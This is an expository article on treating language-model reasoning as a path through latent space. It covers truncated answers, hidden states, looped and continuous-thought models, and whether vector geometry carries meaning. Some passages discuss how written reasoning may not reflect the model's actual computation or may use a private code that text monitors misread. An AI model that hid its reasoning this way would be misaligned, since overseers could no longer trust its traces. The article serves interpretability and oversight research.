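# Reasoning as a path through a language model's latent semantic space, and truncated answers as a way to trace it

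## How a language model thinks before it answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Given an arithmetic problem, it first writes a few sentences of calculation, which the user may never see, and then the number. These steps improve answers to hard problems, and AI developers now train their models to produce them.

It is less clear what the working does inside the model. One influential account describes it as movement through an internal space where nearby points have similar meanings. Each stretch of working moves the model to a new position, and the answer depends on where it ends up. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the writing of text as "a trajectory through the model's representation space". To trace this path, a researcher stops the working partway, makes the model answer at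 once, and treats that answer as a sign of how far the model has got. With enough stopping points, the method should show a conclusion forming.

### Tokens, one at a time

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) includes a word problem in which Albert buys 2 large pizzas with 16 slices each and 2 small pizzas with 8 slices each. The task is to find how many slices he has in total, and the answer is 48.

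The model receives text as a series of numbers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. In one of the textbook's examples, these numbers go as high as 104,807.

A language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, the sequence "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. A program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. This step is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely token. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. If it adds "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The process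 repeats until the program picks a special token that means stop.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, write one turn of the loop as

u_t ~ p_θ( · | P, u_1, …, u_{t−1})

where P is the prompt, u_t is the token at step t, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed. Chance enters only at the sampling step. The probabilities themselves follow from the parameters and the tokens so far. One run on the pizza problem may start with the large pizzas and another with the small ones, and from that token on the two runs have different inputs.

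### The reasoning trace

A language model generates the tokens of its reasoning in the same way as any others. Users first got models to write out their reasoning through chain-of-thought prompting, which meant putting a few worked solutions in the prompt or adding an instruction such as "let's think step by step". Developers now train models to do this. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make correct responses more likely. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* that the reward in this training also depends on layout. The Qwen3 models, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, have to put their reasoning between an opening marker and a closing marker, with the answer after it.

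Armin Ronacher, a software developer, describes a similar layout in gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The analysis is plain text between two labels, one that opens the analysis and one that opens the final reply. Companies that sell access to closed models usually hide the analysis, so research on it relies heavily on models with public weights.

For Albert's pizzas, the reasoning trace (everything between the markers) might run:

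> The large pizzas have 2 × 16 = 32 slices. The small ones have 2 × 8 = 16. Together that makes 32 + 16 = 48.

The answer, 48, comes after the closing marker. A prefix is the question plus the trace up to a chosen point. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) cuts traces between sentences. Cut that way, this example has four prefixes: the question alone, and the question followed by the first one, two or three sentences of the trace.

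### Layers and hidden states

A language model turns input tokens into output probabilities with a large network, almost always a transformer. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 to 96 or more according to an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer computes a new vector at every token position, and each of these vectors is called a hidden state. A model with 40 layers that reads 100 tokens therefore computes 4,000 hidden states.

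Within a layer, a step with the name attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a smaller network then transforms the result at each position separately. At its core, attention is a weighted sum,

a_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} α_ij x_j

where x_j is the vector at position j, and the weight α_ij grows with the match between x_j and x_i. (Real models apply learned matrices first, so training determines what counts as a match.) The textbook's example is a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The vector for "it" starts out the same as in any other sentence. Attention then draws in the vectors for "chicken" and "road", since at that point the pronoun could still refer to either. Because the sum covers only positions up to i, later tokens never alter the hidden states of earlier ones.

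The prediction itself comes from a single hidden state, the one at the last position in the last layer. A matrix turns it into a score z_v for each token v in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

When the trace about the pizzas reaches "32 + 16 =", the one vector at the equals sign must contain whatever makes "48" the likely next token, even though it began in the first layer as the standard embedding for an equals sign. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess reasoning in language models, describes how the whole vector is then reduced to one word, which the model must reread as ordinary text before it can build on it.

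### How a vector can carry meaning

Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists noticed this in the 1950s, and it offers a way to represent meaning with numbers. In the same draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) count how often words appear near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. "Information" has counts of 5, 3,982 and 3,325. "Digital" has counts of 5, 1,683 and 1,670, and "cherry" has counts of 442, 8 and 2. Each set of three counts is a vector, or a point in three-dimensional space. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, v·w / (|v||w|). For counts like these, it ranges from 0 for vectors at right angles to 1 for vectors that point the same way. The cosine is 0.996 for "information" and "digital" and 0.018 for "information" and "cherry". Language models instead learn their vectors while learning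 to predict the next token. The individual numbers have no clear interpretation, but the vectors still form a semantic space, meaning one in which words with similar meanings tend to be close together.

### The picture as an argument

The travel picture is easier to test as an argument with four premises.

1. At every prefix the model is in a definite state, which fixes the probabilities of everything it will write next.
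2. Such states have places in a space where closeness means likeness of meaning.
3. Reasoning moves the model through that space in an ordered way, and the content of the reasoning tokens does the moving.
4. A truncated answer, the one a model gives when a researcher cuts its reasoning off at a prefix, shows where the model stands at that prefix.

Therefore a series of truncated answers, taken at successive prefixes, traces how the conclusion forms.

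The claim that the model has a definite state at each prefix is the easiest to support. The parameters and the tokens so far determine the probabilities of the next token, so something must count as the state, although researchers disagree about whether it is the tokens or the hidden states.

Placing these states in a semantic space requires many further assumptions. Zhou and colleagues start from an old idea in cognitive science, that meanings are positions in a geometric space, and extend it from words to reasoning. They take the prompt P and the first t steps of the reasoning, S_t = (P, x_1, …, x_t), compute one vector for the whole sequence, y_t = Ψ(S_t), and assume that y_1, y_2 and so on are points along a smooth curve. People can judge how similar "cherry" and "digital" are, but it is much less clear what it means for two unfinished arguments to be similar, such as the pizza trace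 after one sentence and after two. The similarity could be in topic, logical progress, or nearness to the answer.

Researchers also place the path in different spaces. Sun and colleagues record the model's own hidden states just before each new step. In Zhou and colleagues' work, the function Ψ can be a separate model that turns whole passages into vectors. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) places the path in the space of token embeddings, the vectors that enter the model's first layer. A finding about the path in one of these spaces may not hold in another.

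The premise about movement contains two claims, that hidden states follow an ordered path and that the reasoning steps produce that path. The first could be true without the second. Hidden states might pass through the same regions in the same order on every problem simply because the trace gets longer, in which case a step like "2 × 16 = 32" would have no part in producing the path.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the truncated answers for the four pizza prefixes are 24, 40, 48 and 48. One possible explanation is that the model, with no working, adds 16 and 8 and overlooks that Albert bought two pizzas of each size. The first sentence of working may then correct the count for the large pizzas, and the second may correct the count for the small ones. After that, the answer stays at 48. This last condition, in which the truncated answer already equals the final answer and no longer changes,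 is called commitment.

The story may be correct, but the numbers alone are not enough to establish it. After two sentences, the trace contains 32 and 16 but not their sum. The model may have already worked out 48, or it may add the numbers only when asked for an answer. The researcher also has to add text to end the reasoning, so the answer comes from a slightly different prefix. Finally, an answer is a very coarse measure of the model's state, since the hidden states after two sentences differ from those after three, yet both prefixes give 48.

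A finer reading keeps the probability of every candidate answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define

p_k(a) = p_θ(Y = a | Q, C_1, …, C_k)

the probability that the model ends on answer a, given the question Q and the first k reasoning tokens. In their opening illustration the answer 12 leads at first and then loses its probability to 18, which is about as clear a picture of a conclusion forming as anyone could draw. They estimate these probabilities by letting the model carry on from each prefix many times, however, and not by cutting it off. The result is a forecast of where the reasoning will end. What the model would answer now is a separate matter, and the two can differ: on the bare pizza question a model might blurt out 24 if it had to answer at once and still reach 48 nearly every time it had room to work.

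### What depends on the argument

The main question is whether readers can trust written reasoning as an account of how the model reached its decision. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, distinguish the reasoning tokens, which are the symbols the model writes, from the reasoning text, which is what those symbols mean to someone reading them as English. Because the text reads like a person working towards an answer, readers may believe they are seeing how the model got there and give the answer more credit than it deserves. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing requires the written reasoning to describe the computation that produced that answer.

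Truncated answers may offer a way to check a model's reasoning without assuming that the written text is accurate. If the model already answered 48 when given only the question, then the three sentences about pizzas did not lead it to that answer, even though they appear to. The model might still have used them to verify the answer, so an early answer does not by itself make the rest of the trace a sham. But a person who oversees a model by reading its reasoning needs to know which sentences could have changed the outcome, and truncated answers provide a way to find out if the argument holds.

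The other practical matter is how much reasoning a model needs. Every reasoning token requires another run through all the model's layers. If the answer has settled a third of the way through, an operator could stop there and skip the remaining computation. If the answer can still change late, stopping early would keep wrong answers that further reasoning would have corrected. Any rule that stops the model once its truncated answers hold steady rests on the assumption that a steady answer is final. Ballon and colleagues name "how to stop, how to trust, and how to reuse" as central design questions for systems built on reasoning models. Reuse is possible because an operator can also give one model's unfinished trace to another model to complete.

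## What the model's state is partway through its reasoning

The simplest candidate for the state is the text so far. Levy and colleagues defend it in an account they call State over Tokens. They treat the model as a function M that reads a sequence of tokens and returns one more. If S_0 is the user's question, then

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where ⊕ joins the new token to the end of the sequence. The function then runs again on the whole of the longer sequence. Because sampling involves chance, they count the random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices, as part of the input. Nothing else passes from one run to the next.

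Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each round, they can read the board, think, and add one word. They have to write anything worth keeping on the board, perhaps in abbreviations that no visitor would understand. The person stands for the model, the words for the reasoning tokens, and the ten seconds for the limited computation the layers can do per token.

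A hard problem needs more work than one round allows, and the board lets the work of many short rounds accumulate. But a word on the board only has to be useful in the next round. If the number 32 is on the board, it may have come from 2 × 16, from 16 + 16 or from a lucky guess, and the next round starts with the same 32 in each case. So written steps can improve an answer without describing how the model reached it. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports large gains from written reasoning on tests of recall and state-tracking, and calls the pattern consistent with State over Tokens. The pattern does fit, but almost any account in which reasoning tokens help would predict it too.

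### What the board leaves out

Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems, to attack two beliefs about reasoning text. Each number follows from the earlier ones:

C_n = Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} C_i C_{n−1−i}, with C_0 = 1

A function that reads the sequence so far and appends the next number writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get 42, it has to compute 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1, but it writes only the total. If it computed two numbers per call and wrote only the second, the output would be 1, 5, 42, which shows even less of the work. The misconception of completeness is the belief that the text shows all the work.

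The other misconception is shared meaning, the belief that the tokens mean the same thing to the model as they do to a reader. Suppose the function adds 10 to every number before writing it and subtracts 10 on reading it back. The board now shows 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Every entry looks wrong, but the function can still subtract 10 from the last one and report 42. Similarly, a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach" might serve the model as a marker for something unrelated to reconsidering.

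The argument about completeness is convincing, because dozens of layers of computation go into a single token. The example of the shifted Catalan numbers shows only that a private code is possible. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on ordinary language may push models towards using words in their ordinary senses.

Some evidence suggests that the code is not very private. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cut the traces of three stronger models into ten segments and gave growing portions to four weaker models, which could continue reasoning from there. Their accuracy generally rose as they received more of the trace. When both the stronger and the weaker model solved a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 88% of cases the weaker model first succeeded with a portion that did not yet contain the answer. Some of the weaker models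 could have solved some of these problems unaided, so the 88% overstates the help. Even so, the weaker models' accuracy should not rise like this if the traces were in a code as private as the shifted numbers. The models might still share a convention that people misread, particularly as two of the weaker models belong to the same Qwen3 family as two of the stronger ones.

### Stored attention values

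At each layer, attention computes a key and a value for every position. Each later position uses the key to set the weight α, then adds the value, multiplied by α, to its weighted sum. Real systems store the keys and values in a KV cache, so each new token requires fresh work at only one position instead of a rereading of the whole text. The cache looks like a memory that the model keeps alongside the text.

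The cache is a memory only in the sense that it saves calculations the model could repeat. Later tokens never alter earlier hidden states, so an engineer could delete the cache and rebuild it from the tokens and the parameters, with only rounding differences. Because of such differences, other inputs in the same batch can slightly change a model's output, so *The Weight of Silence* evaluates its latent models on one chess board at a time. Levy and colleagues adjust the whiteboard story to reflect that the cache can be rebuilt. Before each round, the person rereads the board from the beginning and tries to predict every word, which reconstructs the thinking that led to it, and the cache saves the model from having to repeat this work.

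*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes the cache as an exact internal state. It correctly argues that the next cache depends only on the current cache and the incoming token. This is compatible with State over Tokens, though it sounds like the opposite view, because a system can have more than one complete description. The token sequence is a compact description, and it determines the cache, which is a larger one.

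The claim in *KV-PRM* (2026) that the cache holds far more information per position than the text is harder to reconcile with this. The cache adds no information for anyone who can run the model, because they can compute it from the tokens. But a program given only the finished text would have to work out what the cache already contains.

The model's state depends on the order of the tokens, so a list of the facts available so far doesn't fully determine it. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, which means a trace affects only the tokens after it. *Trace as State* (2026) compares two ways of giving a model the same trace, either as a state that conditions its processing or as an addition at the end. On one task in GraphWalks, a test of navigating a very large graph, the choice changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's exact-match score by 38.8 percentage points. On a recall task with an even longer input,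 the difference was 3.2 points, small enough to be noise.

### Why the tokens do not settle the matter

So the tokens and the model's parameters determine its state at every prefix, but reading the tokens does not show what the model has computed from them. In the pizza example, the prefix that stops at 32 and 16 and the parameters together determine whether some hidden state already encodes 48, but a reader cannot tell from the prefix alone.

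A token sequence is also a state only for a particular model. Cheng and colleagues gave different models identical prefixes of a borrowed reasoning trace and made them answer immediately. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the models differed in accuracy before they had seen any of the trace, and the gaps persisted through much of it. How far a model has got therefore depends on the model as well as the text, and the natural place to check it is the hidden states.

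The relevant sense of "state" depends on the method. To get a truncated answer, a researcher cuts the trace, adds a stopping suffix (text that ends the reasoning and asks for the answer), and runs the model. In free continuation, the model instead keeps reasoning from the prefix until it reaches an answer. Both methods require only the tokens, although researchers use them to draw conclusions about the model's internals.

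An activation probe, a small classifier that reads some fact from hidden states, requires access to the model's internals. Its designer has to choose a layer and a position, and a probe at one position can miss what the model has stored at others. Internal quantities are also not freely interchangeable. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) tested a confidence score that tracks hidden states from layer to layer, and found that it performed poorly when cached keys and values replaced the hidden states, even though the tokens determine both quantities. A text monitor, a second model that reads the trace and judges what it shows, depends on the shared meaning that Levy and colleagues question.

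### Depth and time

The hidden states also lie along two different paths. At a single position i, the vector passes up through the L layers:

h_i^(1), h_i^(2), …, h_i^(L)

This is movement in depth. The top-layer vectors at successive tokens form a different series, which is movement in time:

h_1^(L), h_2^(L), h_3^(L), …

Attention lets a layer read what the layer below it produced at earlier positions, so information moves to higher layers and later positions, never to lower layers. Because no layer sits above the top one, its output affects later computation only through the token that the program samples from it, which then enters at the bottom layer.

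Reasoning tokens add computing power because the model runs through its layers again for each one. If each layer could do one step of a calculation, a 40-layer model could do at most 40 steps in sequence before producing a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it do up to 40 more. The idea of reasoning as a path mainly describes how the model's state changes from one prefix to the next. A path through the layers may show only the routine the model uses to process any token.

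Looped models prolong the movement in depth by sending the vectors through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Several groups have released such models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters, according to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which follows eight of them loop by loop. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 grade-school arithmetic problems and measured how far each layer's hidden state was from its value after 128 loops. In three models, the distance shrank quickly as each layer's state settled at its own fixed point, so the vector eventually passed through the same sequence of states on every loop. In the fourth model, Ouro, the states kept drifting.

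Part of the explanation is that some looped models receive the original input again on every loop. For models without normalisation on the main vector, Blayney and colleagues write the update as

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + R

where x_t is the hidden state after t loops, e is the input embedding and R collects the nonlinear terms. If the spectral radius of A (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is below 1, the linear part of the update gradually erases the old state while the input keeps pulling the vector to the same place. In a Llama model converted to loops, the radius was 0.48. Without the repeated input, A is the identity matrix and nothing fades. Hidden states can thus keep moving long after they have stopped getting anywhere, and the length of a path in depth is a poor measure of reasoning.

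Looping also widens the gap between the computation a model does and the tokens it writes. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical construction in which one written token summarises many consecutive steps, and conjectures that the number of reasoning tokens need not measure how much serial computation a model does. The hidden steps may also be hard to read. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) decoded looped models during their passes and found that many of the expected intermediate values were only weakly present, especially early on, even when the final answer was correct. None of this contradicts State over Tokens. The prefix still determines everything, except that some looped models start from a random vector, which the random seed must then also determine.

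### When a vector replaces the word

Continuous-thought models are a harder case. Coconut, the best-known method of this kind, skips the step in which the top-layer vector becomes a word. After a marker that opens the reasoning, it feeds the vector straight back as the next input:

e_{t+1} = g(h_t)

Here h_t is the top-layer hidden state at step t and e_{t+1} is the input at the next position. In Coconut, g leaves the vector unchanged, while in CODI, a related method, g is a small trained network. After a preset number of steps, often six, another marker ends the reasoning and the model answers in words.

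The recursion of Levy and colleagues has nothing to append during those six steps. The visible text is the same after one vector as after five, so the tokens no longer carry all of the reasoning. The state is still definite. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes the vectors as a deterministic product of the input. With no sampling between steps, the question, the parameters and the step count fix every vector, so a researcher could delete the vectors and compute them again.

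Some models write out reasoning steps that a person could read, but compute their next token from a summary of those steps. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), the model generates thoughts in English, compresses them into a fixed-size state and adds that state to later inputs. The English never enters the model's context. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise summarises each finished step and deletes its keys and values.

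### Whether the answer needs the vectors

If the reasoning happens in the vectors, removing them should ruin the answer. Several groups tried removing them in 2026. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, used ProsQA, a logic test built from made-up categories: every dax is a wug, every wug is a blicket, Rex is a dax, so is Rex a blicket or a gorple? Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared ProsQA with arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset. *The Weight of Silence* trained a 14-billion-parameter model to choose chess moves after four silent vectors and counted how many moves were legal.

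| Test | Model | Score with vectors (%) | Score without (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | GPT-2, adapted with Coconut | 99.0 | 99.0 | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |
| Logic | GPT-2, adapted with Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | Aswal and colleagues |
| Simplified logic | Two-layer model, Coconut from scratch | 94.5 | 13.8 | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |
| Arithmetic | GPT-2, adapted with Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | Aswal and colleagues |
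| Arithmetic | GPT-2, adapted with CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | Aswal and colleagues |
| Arithmetic | GPT-2, Coconut with mixed training stages | 30.8 | 39.1 | Aswal and colleagues |
| Legal chess moves | Qwen3-14B, latent training then reinforcement learning | 58 | 57 | *The Weight of Silence* |

On the logic test, a model that had learned language before its Coconut training hardly needed the vectors. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues decoded them, the final answer ranked first from the start, with no progression through the intermediate categories. The model seems to solve the puzzle while it reads the question and then copy the answer forward. A small model trained from scratch on the task did depend on its vectors, so Coconut training can produce real silent reasoning. Prior language training apparently makes a shortcut easier to find.

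Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, reached the same result by, in effect, truncating silent reasoning. They inserted the end-of-reasoning marker early, after zero to five vectors, and checked whether the answer matched the one after six. On two logic tests, the models rarely needed any vectors to give a stable answer, whereas models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their steps. They also trained single models that could each answer directly, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning in vectors. On the logic tests, reasoning in vectors scored at most 0.3 percentage points higher than answering directly, which suggests that the reported advantage of latent reasoning on those tests came from the training.

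Arithmetic is different, but the fall from 35.7% to 7.7% probably overstates how much the vectors contribute. A GPT-2 model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer arithmetic problems immediately got 16.8%, about twice what the Coconut model got without its vectors, probably because Coconut training never prepared the model to answer without them. The version with mixed training stages supports this explanation, since it did better when Aswal and colleagues removed its vectors.

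The results also depend on what replaces the vectors. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaced one vector at a time with zeros. In several models this changed 10% to 20% of arithmetic answers or more, but mostly under 10% of answers to common-sense questions. However, zeros can disrupt a model even when the content of the vectors makes no visible difference. When the chess study put random noise of normal size in all four positions, 60% of moves were legal, no worse than with the real vectors. With zeros, only 9% were. The difference between arithmetic and common sense in Li and colleagues' results is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

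Aswal and colleagues provide better evidence that models use the vectors for arithmetic. They ran a model on a question with a different answer, then inserted the vectors from the original question. On arithmetic, this moved the Coconut and CODI models back towards their original answers more effectively than restoring other parts of the input did. It had no effect on the logic test. They conclude that the influence of the vectors is a matter of degree.

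The vectors are also sometimes readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could decode a correct series of arithmetic steps in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models got right, compared with 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. They could decode series from unrelated problems at most 8% of the time. But vectors can be readable without contributing to the model's reasoning, since Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in a control model that had fixed placeholder tokens and fed no vectors back.

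Li and colleagues also decoded answers after each silent step. Common-sense questions mostly became answerable within the first few steps, while more arithmetic problems kept becoming answerable up to the sixth. In both cases, the output could start to favour an answer before the hidden states had settled on it. When this happens, dating the conclusion by the decoded answer puts it earlier than dating it by the hidden states.

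## What makes a space of states semantic

Li and colleagues showed that decoded answers and hidden states can place the same conclusion at different points in the reasoning. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether each space they use is semantic.

Researchers have drawn trajectories in four kinds of space.

| Space | What a point is | What a small distance means | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
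| Hidden states at a chosen layer | The vector at one token position, or an average over several | The model's internal vectors are alike at that layer | Other layers and positions |
| Sentence encoder | The vector that a separate model computes from the text | The texts are alike by the standard of the encoder's training | Anything the reasoning model computed but did not write |
| Distances to the answers | One number per option, smaller for likelier options | The options look about equally good or bad to the model | Any content that does not affect the options |
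| Answer probabilities | One probability per candidate answer | The model would give a similar mix of answers | The same, plus any answer missing from the list |

Hidden states are closest to the model's own computation, but the path at layer 10 may differ from the path at layer 30. A separate encoder avoids the choice of layer and works even for closed models. But it puts two models with the same prefix at the same point, even if one is much nearer to the answer.

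The two answer spaces keep only information about the result. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reduces a model's output to eight probabilities, one for each day of the week and one for everything else. It compares two such lists p and q by the Hellinger distance, |√p − √q| / √2, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. In a space like this, a lucky guess and a finished proof are the same point if the model gives the same probabilities in both cases.

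### Concepts as directions

Researchers usually expect hidden states to carry meaning because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents concepts as directions. The hypothesis comes partly from the finding that, in word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". This pattern is less consistent than the example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one evaluation and under 30% in a larger one.

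For language models, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, state the hypothesis as

h = a_1 c_1 + a_2 c_2 + … + a_k c_k

where h is a hidden state, each c_j is the direction for one concept, and each a_j is a positive strength. Only a few of the model's many concepts appear in any one sum. "Paris" might combine France, capital cities and art, with nothing for baseball. The directions are nearly at right angles, so later layers can pick out one concept with little interference from the rest.

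*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons why training might produce this arrangement. Much of a network consists of affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), which can handle directions with little distortion. Networks also rescale their vectors between layers, which doesn't change the vectors' directions. But the paper calls the strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, "almost certainly false".

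The weak version, in which some features are directions, is much safer and therefore hard to refute. Lee and colleagues point out that a positive result for one feature or model does not carry over to the next. A negative result can also mislead. When researchers trained linear probes on a model of the board game Othello to distinguish black discs from white, the probes were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99% when the researchers trained them to distinguish "my" discs from "your" discs instead, so the information had been there in linear form under a different description. Nobody knows the right descriptions for unfinished arguments, so failing to find a direction for "nearly solved" would prove little.

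### Concepts as curves

Days of the week do not fit along a single direction, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found the days arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to solve problems like "two days after Monday". This led to a broader version of the hypothesis, in which the hidden state is still a sum, but a concept may occupy several dimensions and trace out a manifold (here, a curve or a curved surface).

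Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, connect such a curve to distance in meaning. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the years from 1900 to 1999, and assume that each value z has its own unit vector φ(z). They further assume that, for nearby values, the cosine between two vectors depends only on the distance d between the values:

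cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²)

where g falls as d grows. The squared gap between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos. Since g(0) = 1, this is approximately −2g′(0)d² when d is small. Each short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times the matching step in meaning, and adding up the steps shows that lengths along the whole curve are proportional to distances in meaning. In a small GPT-2 model, the order of the years along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99.

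This is about the best support the semantic premise has, but it covers only a single concept, after other material has been separated out. Distance also has to be measured along the curve, because a straight line between two colours on opposite sides of a colour wheel passes through the middle, where there may be no colour at all.

Most of the curve may also carry no meaning. Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth ring through the seven weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B and pushed the model's vector around it at an early layer. The later layers barely responded to movement near each day but changed abruptly between days, as if there were seven separate states. Points between days did not encode the time of day. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute, while an equally large push off the ring changed it by one to two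 hours. When a sentence left the day uncertain, the vector moved towards the centre of the ring and stayed on one day's side. Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently. But a smooth line through the points of a reasoning trace needs the same check before anyone interprets the stretches between them.

Hidden states seem to encode less in curves than in directions. Mackey and colleagues separate the two by their geometry. A vector that represents a concept by its direction points along the surface on which the hidden states lie, whereas a vector from the centre of a circle to its edge is perpendicular to the circle. In three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the part along the surface held most of the readable content, except on tasks with a known curved structure. However, they read the content with a linear map, which may have biased the result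 towards linear content.

### Directions do not supply distances

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that none of the common forms of the hypothesis defines how to measure angles or lengths. Researchers who support it with cosines have added their own way of measuring. Describing reasoning as a path through a space also requires a way of measuring, because it depends on how close states are to each other.

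The last layer shows the problem most clearly. A model scores token y after text x by the product λ(x)·γ(y), where λ(x) is the final hidden state and γ(y) is the vector for the token. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, one can pick any invertible matrix A and constant vector γ_0 and replace the two vectors by

ℓ(x) = A^(−T) λ(x) and g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ_0)

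The new score is λ(x)·γ(y) − λ(x)·γ_0. The subtracted term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves every probability unchanged, but the angles between states can change. For example, one such transformation leaves the state (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1). This raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.71, so two states that were unrelated by this measure are now fairly similar.

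Mackey and colleagues partly defend ordinary distance. The network adds vectors together and normalises them by their ordinary length as they pass through the layers, so zero and length have a special role in its computation. Yao and colleagues also find that it matters where in the network we measure. Rescaling the queries and keys inside attention can change every angle there without changing the model's function, but this rescaling does not affect the main vector that passes from layer to layer. Cosines between these main vectors are therefore easier to defend than cosines between keys, though using them is still a choice.

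### Twelve, thirteen and two languages

Suppose two prefixes are identical except that one ends with "the answer is 12" and the other with "the answer is 13". The conclusions are incompatible, but the hidden states could be very similar. If each state were the sum of 100 perpendicular concept vectors of equal length, and the two states shared all but the one for the conclusion, their cosine similarity would be 0.99. A probe trained to read the number could easily find the difference, but it would have little effect on the overall distance between the states.

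A sentence encoder is likely to do worse. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used encoders on invented financial sentences and found that they generally struggled with numerical detail, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. The test did not use reasoning traces, but mathematical traces consist largely of this kind of detail.

In the answer spaces, the two prefixes are as far apart as possible, with a Hellinger distance of 1 if the model is certain each time. But the answers 12 and 13 are then as far apart as 12 and 5,000, so a slip in the last addition counts as just as large an error as a complete misreading of the question.

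"The answer is 48" and "die Antwort ist 48" state the same conclusion in English and German, but only the number is common to both. In the answer spaces they are one point, provided the model is equally sure in both languages. A multilingual encoder trained on translations should put them close together, but an English-only one may not. For hidden states, *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou et al.) offers some evidence from the same logical arguments written about different topics and in different languages. Position mainly followed the subject matter. The common logical form appeared only in how the position changed from step to step, that is, in the velocity and curvature of the path.

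Of the four spaces, only the two based on answers handle both cases reliably, and they do so by discarding everything except the answer. They may be enough for tracing how a conclusion forms, but they are a poor basis for the larger claim that reasoning moves through a space of meanings.

### Landscape of Thoughts

*Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one just mentioned) plots reasoning traces in a space of distances to the answer choices. Its standard case uses ten traces from Llama-3.1-70B for each of 50 algebra problems from AQuA, a multiple-choice dataset.

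A program cuts each trace into sentences. After every sentence, it takes the prefix so far, s_i, and computes how probable the model finds the text of each option c_j as a continuation. It turns that probability into a distance:

d(s_i, c_j) = p(c_j | s_i)^(−1/|c_j|)

where |c_j| is the number of tokens in the option. This quantity is the perplexity of the option, and the exponent keeps long options from looking unlikely merely because they are long. The program then divides the distances by their sum. If three one-token options have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the raw distances are 1.67, 3.33 and 10, and the finished point is (0.11, 0.22, 0.67).

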